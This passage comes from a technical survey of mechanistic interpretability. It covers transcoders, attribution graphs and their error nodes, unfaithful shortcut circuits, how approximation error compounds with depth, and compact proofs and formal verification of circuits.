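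Gao and Gao argue that the groups are large because each head can write only a limited amount. No head in Qwen directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs direct contributions from at least seven heads. They infer that no single head could be responsible for the answer. The arithmetic is correct but covers only direct effects. In their results, the two heads that compute the class of the new sentence carry 40% of the effect of changing that sentence, mostly through later heads.

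Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers, which lowered the margin on rare-word labels by 0.89. Amplifying the remaining three made up for only part of this loss. Multiplying their output by four reduced the loss to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The removed readers must therefore supply something that these three lack, beyond additional output strength.

The circuit also fails a strict test of minimality, because removing any one reader or brake has little effect on the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses a more lenient test, which a head passes if removing it matters once some other heads have been removed. Gao and Gao have not run that test, so some of the 189 heads may be unnecessary.

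## Attribution graphs that are exact for one prompt

The circuits in the previous section consist of attention heads and layers, which often do several unrelated jobs. Attribution graphs use smaller, often interpretable units called features, which a second network learns from the model's activations. For a single prompt, the graph accounts exactly for the input to every active feature and for the output, because it treats everything it leaves unexplained as a constant.

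### Transcoders

A transcoder takes the input of one MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write it as

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec · z + b_dec

where h is the MLP's input, z lists the activations of the features, and f is an activation function. Training keeps almost all entries of z at zero for any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) linked the features of successive layers into circuits.

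A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a single network that covers all the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so the prediction for layer ℓ sums the contributions of features from layers 1 to ℓ. When several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, a CLT can use one feature where per-layer transcoders need one in each layer.

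In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on two models from the AI company Anthropic, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The training minimizes prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized prediction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

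### Building the local replacement model

Substituting the CLT for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which predicted the same next token as the 18-layer model on only about half of the test prompts. To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the neurons of every MLP layer with the CLT's features.
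3. Fix all attention patterns and normalization divisors at their recorded values.
4. At every layer and token position, add a constant equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's prediction. This constant is the error node.

If the true output in some direction is 5 and the features supply 4.2, the error node supplies the other 0.8.

The local replacement model matches the original exactly on this prompt, which we can show one layer at a time. Both models start from the same embeddings. Suppose their residual streams agree before some layer. Attention then produces the recorded output because it uses the recorded attention weights. The features receive the same inputs and take the same values, and their outputs plus the error node equal the true MLP output. The streams therefore still agree after the layer. Repeating this argument for every layer shows that the logits match too.

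This argument works for any CLT, including one whose features never activate. The error nodes would then supply the entire output of every MLP layer, and the match would still be exact.

The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions, so the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of the edge from feature s to feature t as

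A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s. The factor w(s→t) is how much the input to t rises per unit of s, counting only routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. In full,

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d(s, ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · eₜ

where ℓ runs from the layer of s to the layer before t. The vector d(s, ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, eₜ is the direction that t reads, and J(ℓ→t) is the frozen linear map between the two. This map adds up all the paths. Each step on a path either carries the stream forward unchanged or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed attention weight and a fixed matrix.

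For example, suppose s has an activation of 3 on an earlier token. One head attends to that token with a weight of 0.8. If the weight were 1, the head would add 0.5 to the input of t per unit of s. The edge from s to t therefore has a weight of 3 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.2.

The attribution graph has nodes for the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. The edges into a feature are direct effects that add up exactly to its input before the activation function. Hanna and Ameisen describe these effects as exact "conditional on the model's attention patterns and layer normalization denominators". *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same construction to image generation, where each graph explains one feature at one layer, position and generation step rather than a whole image.

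Ameisen and colleagues warn that matching activations do not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. Unlike a Taylor approximation, however, the local replacement model may have the wrong slope at that point. Suppose an MLP computes z², the CLT has learned 1.5z, and z is 2 on this prompt. The true output is 4, the features supply 3, and the error node adds 1. If z rises to 3, the true output is 9, but the local replacement model gives 5.5. The slopes at z = 2 are 4 and 1.5, so the two models respond differently to even a very small change in z.

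### A language model as a linear map at one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtains a similar exactness without learning any features. Many current models use activation functions that multiply a linear term by a nonlinear gate. Golden freezes the gates at their values on one input, along with the attention weights and normalization divisors. The whole model then becomes linear in its token embeddings x₁ to xₖ, and the final output vector is

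y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the relative error was about one part in a million with standard 32-bit arithmetic.

However, Golden notes that the map is valid only at the input where it was computed, and not at nearby inputs. The Swish activation function, x · sigmoid(x), shows why. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives a line through the origin with a slope of 0.881, which reproduces the output exactly. But the true slope is 1.091, because the sigmoid also rises with x, so the frozen version underestimates the change in output from a small increase in x by about a fifth.

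A suitable matrix always exists, since for any nonzero input vector infinitely many matrices map it to a given output. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own weights. A few directions dominate each matrix, and some correspond to sensible words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", for instance, the leading output directions include one for "most", the word the model predicts. But these directions summarize how a matrix would act on all possible embeddings, while the exact match covers only one embedding per token. We therefore need separate evidence before we can take the readable words as a description of the computation.

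### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs show what information an attention head moves between tokens, but not why the head attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and then to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph holds fixed. Their interventions on this prompt also held the attention patterns fixed, so they could not have tested this hypothesis.

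In other cases, the graph omits the main step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model selected that option.

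Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later filled much of this gap. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying the residual stream at the attending position (the query side) by a matrix and by the stream at the other position (the key side). If the two streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

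score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ · (vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the feature activations on the query and key sides, vᵢ and uⱼ are those features' directions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The sum is exact when it includes terms for biases and unexplained remainders.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in their effect on these heads' attention scores. The model then predicted generic names for aunts. This required changing 3–10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many if the other heads' attention patterns were held fixed. The researchers suspect that other heads were compensating, as in self-repair. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature. Steering that feature down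 on the correct option and up on a different one changed the model's answer.

This method's sum is exact for the score before the softmax, but it doesn't fully explain how much attention a token gets, because that also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A pair of features that adds 5 to the score at every position leaves the attention unchanged, even if it is the largest term in the sum. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at other positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

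They also had to give up some of the linearity of the original graphs. With transcoders, the number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features, so they switched to sparse autoencoders, which describe the residual stream after every layer as a sum of a few features. Effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only very close to the original prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which a head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable parts.

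Graphs also leave out inactive features. In Haiku, features for known people suppress a group of "can't answer" features, which is part of why the model answers. But on a question about a famous person, the "can't answer" features are at zero, so they do not appear in the graph. Similarly, the graph for the toy model with a backup unit would contain only a, because b is zero on the actual run.

### Perturbation tests

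The graphs are guaranteed to match the model on the original prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they also predict what happens when something changes. They used the 18-layer model and kept the attention patterns at their original values throughout.

In one test, the researchers removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with the graphs' influence scores, which combine all the paths from one feature to another. The average rank correlation was 0.72.

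Part of this correlation may come from the design of the experiment. When a researcher removes a feature and freezes attention, the features it feeds directly are almost certain to respond as the edges predict, because the experiment and the graph use the same linear map. Ameisen and colleagues make this point and say the real test is whether the graph predicts the knock-on effects. The 0.72 correlation does not separate direct effects from knock-on effects.

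In another test, the researchers perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. They added random directions, added the directions that features read, or altered earlier features. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got much worse over later layers, where the size of the change could be badly wrong even when its direction was roughly right.

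These numbers come from perturbing single token positions in one model. The local replacement model responded somewhat like the original over a short distance, even though the two matched exactly before the perturbation.

Case studies mostly confirmed the graphs' main claims, but at a coarser level. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the sum's last digit and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given a last digit of 2. The graph correctly predicted which path would break, but not the resulting digit.

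Such case studies are also an easier test than checking the graph's prediction for every edge. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often by more than was needed to remove them, and chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

Hanna and Ameisen tested more directly whether some features affect the output through others. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the graph for Qwen3-14B contains features for "accountant", which activate features that promote the article "an". Setting planning features like these to zero made the correct article less likely on prompts that needed "an". When they held all the other features fixed, changing the planning features had much less effect. So the influence of "accountant" on "an" depends largely on intermediate features, as in the graph.

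### Completeness and replacement scores

Error nodes have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation, so a graph that relies heavily on them explains little. Ameisen and colleagues measure this reliance with two scores. To compute them, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

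The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's embeddings rather than from error nodes. The completeness score (which is unrelated to the completeness of circuits in the previous section) looks at one step at a time. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the formulas as

replacement = Σₑ B(t, e)

completeness = Σᵥ B(t, v) · fᵥ / Σᵥ B(t, v)

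where B(t, v) is the influence of node v on the output t, e runs over the embeddings, and v runs over the features and the output itself, which has a weight of 1. The quantity fᵥ is the share of node v's input that does not come from error nodes.

Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps from the prompt to the output, and each step gets 90% of its input from the previous one and 10% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9. The replacement score is 0.9³ = 0.73, because a path counts only if it avoids error nodes at every step. With ten steps, completeness would still be 0.9, but replacement would be only 0.35.

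The replacement score favours short paths. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. On a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This is a rough calculation from two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT's large advantage in replacement score came mostly from having fewer steps, not from explaining each step better. Having fewer steps is an improvement only if the original model doesn't take the omitted steps.

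A graph can also have a high score and be hard to understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs directly from the model's neurons. With all the neurons included, the replacement score is 1.0, because there is nothing left to reconstruct. But many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers train transcoders. The scores also use absolute values, so two edges of +5 and −5 into the same node count as a lot of influence even though they cancel.

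Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base with an average of 10 active features per layer. Over 100 prompts, its average scores were 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, which are typical of current scores. Scores can be much worse on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what triggered the model's refusal.

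In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the MLP weights of Gemma-2-2B to alter one fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and then built graphs for the edited model with a CLT trained on the original. In 20 trials, the median replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by about 0.3, and the median completeness score by about 0.06. Neither score changed appreciably on prompts about related but unedited facts.

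All of these graphs still match the edited model exactly, because the error nodes supply whatever the CLT is missing about the new mechanism, which it has not learned. The measured replacement score fell about five times as much as completeness. Friedman and Song interpret this gap as a sign that the error nodes are absorbing the mismatch, but acknowledge that they are inferring this from two aggregate scores. Some of the gap follows from how the scores are defined. In the chain of three steps, lowering each share from 0.90 to 0.84 lowers the replacement score from 0.73 to 0.59, more than twice the fall in completeness.

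Fine-tuning the CLT on the edited model did not restore the scores, but this was a weak test. Training used general Wikipedia text and stopped after 100 steps, when the CLT already did as well on such text as it had before the edit.

### A shortcut with no error

Even perfect scores do not guarantee that the graph has the right steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is either 1 or −1. The first layer has four units,

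e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer has one, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The output i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT and a pair of per-layer transcoders on all 16 inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer learned to read e, f, g and h, as the real network does. The CLT used no second-layer features. It learned eight first-layer features that work as a lookup table. Four of them each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the answer directly to the second layer's output. The CLT's graph would have no error, but it would show the input determining i directly and leave out the role of e, f, g and h.

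Some readers questioned whether this matters, because a single layer can compute the function, so a CLT with one layer of features might be a good account of what the network does. One reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they make wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and asked for an example. The researchers replied that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the model gets its answer, and that two procedures can agree on every input but work differently.

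We can check both points with a simple shortcut of the same kind. Let i be the sum of the four terms

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

one for each choice of signs. This agrees with the real network on the 16 inputs, and in fact whenever all four inputs lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

| Test | i in the real network | i in the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same input, with e held at 0 | 0 | 1 |
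| a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = 1, d = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has the kind of unusual input the reader asked for. But as the second row shows, a researcher can also find the difference on an ordinary input by intervening on an intermediate unit. The shortcut gives the right output throughout the normal range, but it would give the wrong prediction to someone who planned to disable the network by blocking e.

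### Why sparse training favours shortcuts

The paper argues that the training objective encourages this. A sparsity penalty increases with each active feature, but a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little added penalty. If the penalty depends only on the number of active features, the additional writing does not increase it. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty also depends on the length of everything a feature writes, taken as one long vector. If one feature writes vectors of length 1 to four layers, the total length is √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one such vector have a combined length of 4. An early feature that writes the final answer can therefore add less to the penalty than a chain of features that computes it step by step.

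The evidence from real language models fits this argument but is indirect. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the positive edge weight in the CLT's graphs, while the per-layer transcoders' contributions were spread evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison used existing transcoders from different sources, so differences in training may have contributed to the result.

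The researchers also compared graphs from per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a passage in the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts "sell" after a list of other verbs. The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead. The CLT had no equivalent features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorized the passage. One reader objected that this CLT might have missed a feature. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer transcoders could also be showing structure that the model lacks.

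Results from Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the effect is not always so extreme. In their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features peaked in the middle, at 14.4 in layer 16 of 36, and it peaked in the same layer in a CLT with the activation function that Ameisen and colleagues use. But the early layers had more active features than their low reconstruction error would suggest (13.8 in layer 3), and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation, that early features can write to later layers with little penalty.

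One proposed remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. The researchers have not tested this, but a reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but still allow shortcuts within those layers.

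### A memorized data point

Per-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input, which needs only two units per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On random data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder added a feature that activates on p and outputs all of p. The original layer has no such unit and processes p like any other input. The new feature lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature can replace three.

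An attribution graph for p could then be exact without error nodes and still give the wrong explanation. Suppose the new feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and nothing else is active. On p, the activation is 1 and the output is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the true output is (0.5, 1, 1, 0, …), but the transcoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …). In the real layer, x₁ affects only the first output.

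This mistake shows up in the derivatives, so Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the original layer. The penalty removed the memorized feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models. Each neuron in these models helps represent several concepts, so some of the derivatives reflect this overlap rather than the computation of interest. A transcoder might also lower the derivative penalty artificially by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which would change its derivatives while adding little to the sparsity penalty.

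## How small errors grow with depth, and what proofs about a whole model require

An attribution graph matches the model exactly because its error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss. Without these corrections, each layer of the replacement model passes its error to the next. How far the replacement ends up from the original depends on how the later layers respond to those errors.

### Bounding the accumulated error

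Let xₗ be the residual stream before layer l, to which the layer adds an update gₗ(xₗ). In the replacement network, the stream is yₗ and the approximate layer adds hₗ(yₗ). After this layer, the two streams differ by

yₗ₊₁ − xₗ₊₁ = (yₗ − xₗ) + [gₗ(yₗ) − gₗ(xₗ)] + [hₗ(yₗ) − gₗ(yₗ)]

The first term is the error from earlier layers, the second is the original layer's response to that error, and the third is the new error from the approximation. Write eₗ for the length of yₗ − xₗ. If the update never changes by more than K times the change in its input, and the new error is never longer than ε, then

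eₗ₊₁ ≤ (1 + K)eₗ + ε

Both networks start from the same embeddings, so e₀ = 0. After L layers the error is at most ε · ((1 + K)ᴸ − 1) / K, or Lε if K is zero. The table gives this bound for 18 layers with ε = 0.01, along with two cases in which the new errors point in independent directions.

| Assumptions | Error after 18 layers |
|---|---|
| Worst case, K = 1 | 2,621 |
| Worst case, K = 0.1 | 0.46 |
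| Worst case, K = 0 | 0.18 |
| Independent directions, and each layer lengthens the incoming error by 10% | 0.12 |
| Independent directions, no amplification | 0.04 |

In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths add. That gives √18 · 0.01 ≈ 0.04 in the last row. The worst case requires all the errors to line up and every layer to amplify them as much as it can.

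K is also a pessimistic measure of a single layer. A layer that doubles errors along one of 1,000 directions and leaves the others unchanged has K = 1, but it lengthens a random error by only about 0.15%. The pessimism can still be justified over many layers, because if every layer doubles errors along the same direction, after five layers the part of a random error along that direction is as large as the rest of the error.

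Layers can also damp errors. If each layer removed 10% of the incoming error, the total would stay below 0.1 at any depth. Patrawala and colleagues found some damping of this kind when they doubled a layer's output. But doubling changes the output only along its usual direction, and a transcoder's errors may point in other directions.

For the bound to hold, ε must cover the approximation's error on the inputs it receives in the replacement network, but researchers usually measure a transcoder's error on the original model's activations. They can use those measurements if K instead bounds how much the approximate layer's output changes when its input changes. Either way, a low error on the original activations is not enough to bound the final error.

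### Measured growth

Without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder matched the 18-layer model's top token on only about half the prompts. Top-token agreement is a coarse measure of error, because a tiny error can change the top token when two candidates are almost tied, and a large one can leave it unchanged.

*DifFRACT* compares the error in each block with the drift in the final output. It studies FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image in four steps, each a pass through 57 transformer blocks. The first 19 blocks keep separate streams for the image and the text. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. The normalized squared error ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 for the image transcoders and from 0.001 to 0.011 for the text ones.

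With all 32 transcoders in place and no corrections, the final latents (the compressed image that a decoder turns into pixels) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original model's over 512 prompts. For two vectors of equal length, that makes the squared distance between them 43% of their squared length. The images kept their overall composition but differed in textures and small objects. The researchers conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, but they give no baseline, such as the similarity between images from two different prompts, so it is hard to tell how good 0.78 is.

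They also tested the corrected version, which matches the original on paper. In practice, 16-bit arithmetic rounds the two computations differently. The resulting discrepancy grew with every block, to an average of 0.006 in the image stream and 0.018 in the text stream. The researchers then used the corrected version for one of the four generation steps and the original model for the others:

| Step that used the corrected version | Mean squared error in the final latents |
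|---|---|
| First | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.0031 |
| Third | 0.00054 |
| Fourth | 0.000079 |

Each extra step after the substitution multiplied the squared error by roughly 6 to 8, and so the length of the error by 2.4 to 2.8. If the rounding errors start out about equally large at each step, the model is amplifying them. The final image was still very close to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.985 even in the first row.

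The transcoders' errors also limit what the graphs explain. In the pruned graphs for image-stream features, interpretable features supplied 46% of the target's input and error nodes supplied 30%. For text features, where the transcoders are more accurate, interpretable features supplied 84%.

The researchers used interventions to check predictions about whole images. In the graphs, the text stream's share of the attribution fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never did. More specific predictions were less accurate. On prompts that asked for five objects, amplifying the features for "five" raised the average number of objects from 5.31 to 6.44, further from the requested five.

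In another test, the researchers tried to make the model draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. Suppressing four features chosen with the help of a graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images. Choosing three of the four features by how often they were active together with the target feature gave the requested colour in 76.7% of images, which is not significantly different. However, suppressing the features chosen with the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

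### Reconstructing layers and preserving the output

The size of an error matters less than whether later layers use the part of the stream it changes. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and later layers use only the first. An approximation of a layer with an error of (0, 0.5) is five times less accurate than one with an error of (0.1, 0), but only the smaller error changes the model's output.

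*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a difference like this in real models. The researchers kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, typically around 50 per token, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this alone produced a squared error larger than the variance of the layer's output, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

They then passed the pruned output through a learned linear map. The layers still had a much higher reconstruction error than transcoders, but the whole model's predictions were closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. Adding a learned connection from the layer's input improved reconstruction but not the predictions. The pattern held in other models.

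The researchers infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That may be right, but they trained the linear map partly to match the original model's predictions and compared it with existing transcoders, which did not get this extra training. Some of the advantage could come from the training objective rather than from the neurons.

They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the original layer's. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, so it determines how the layer responds to a small incoming error. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from "neuron features", whose input and output directions closely match those of a single neuron. The remaining features had a similarity of only about 0.05.

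The value of 0.3 is less of a concern than it seems, because any replacement that uses a few dozen units at a time will miss much of the full matrix. Pruned neurons have the same limitation, and without the linear map they matched or beat the transcoder in late layers. The value of 0.05 is more worrying, because these other features help predict the layer's output but contribute little to its response to a change, which is what an intervention tests. The paper did not compare these responses with the results of actual interventions.

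The other features were also less reproducible. Two transcoders with about 256,000 features each, trained from different random starting points, shared only about 20,400, of which 12,600 were neuron features. An experiment on addition in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that neuron features are important. Ablating the contributions of neuron features that matched known arithmetic neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

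### Compact proofs

Tests on a sample of prompts cannot rule out a large error on some other prompt. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of a small transformer to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs.

The proofs cover 151 trained copies of a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layers. The input is four numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any model with this architecture, the number is no higher than that model's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

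The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. Shorter proofs rely on how the model works. Its head attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. To show that the model is right about 50, 3, 7, 20, the program only needs to check related sequences that mix 50 and 20 with only 3s or only 7s. It therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, so the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs bound parts of the calculation separately instead of considering three numbers together.

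| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than a proof that runs every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points.

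Bounding parts separately can give a needlessly loose bound because the worst cases of different parts may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part contributes 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and another contributes 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0. The mean+diff trick moves the average effect of y from the second part into the first, so that the program has to use the same y for both. In this example, that raises the lower bound to 10.

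Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation" because it replaces the parts that an explanation leaves out with the values that would lower the model's performance most, rather than with zeros or averages. These replacements lower performance less when the explanation is good. Proofs that treated the attention scores as a single pattern (larger numbers get more attention) gave tighter bounds for models in which that pattern was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long.

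*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation by how short a proof it allows and how tight a bound that proof gives. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound may be the fault of the proof technique rather than the explanation. For example, the mean+diff trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy without any change to the model or to the researchers' understanding of it.

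### Errors without a known structure

The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. A single pattern approximated the product very well, but computing the product takes time, so the researchers also tried approximating each matrix separately. Each error was small, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

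Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". They arose here within a single attention head, and the researchers expect a similar problem across the layers of deeper networks.

There may be no short explanation for why errors cancel. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have effectively random signs, their sum could be as large as 100 but is typically around 1. Proving that it is close to 1 for a particular network may require adding up all 10,000 errors, and the proof is then no longer compact. Gross and colleagues speculate that this is often the case in neural networks. One option they suggest is to replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of what is typical, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

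The results cover one toy task and models without MLP layers or normalization. Even there, the researchers could not find a much shorter way to verify how the head copies numbers, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the model from their proofs.

### Circuits checked over a region of inputs

Compact proofs guarantee a model's accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead guarantees that a circuit stays close to the full model. It uses a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region violates a condition.

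They define two guarantees. A circuit is input-robust if

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region

with everything outside the circuit fixed at a constant, such as zero. It is patching-robust if, on each of a few reference inputs, the same bound holds whenever the components outside the circuit take values they could have on some input in the region. This second guarantee addresses the problem that a circuit's score can depend on what replaces the rest of the model.

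The researchers check the first guarantee by joining the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. For the second guarantee, they add another input that determines the values outside the circuit. The search starts from the full model and removes a component only if the verifier confirms that the bound still holds.

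The table compares input-robust circuits with circuits that the same search finds when it checks only the sample images. Each circuit covers three images and small changes to them, and the sizes are averages.

| Task | Components in the network | Size, checked on samples | Share of these that are robust | Size, verified | Time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
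| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Objects and animals | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway position | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search accepts only robust circuits, so all the verified circuits are robust. The informative result is that they need only a few more components. The sample-based search took less than a second.

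The regions are small. For digits, each input value could change by up to 0.01. With a limit of 0.05, none of the sample-based circuits were robust, and the verified circuits contained 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so they hardly simplified it. Circuits required to be robust to patching were also large in the network that recognizes objects and animals, where they kept 65.6 of 72 filters.

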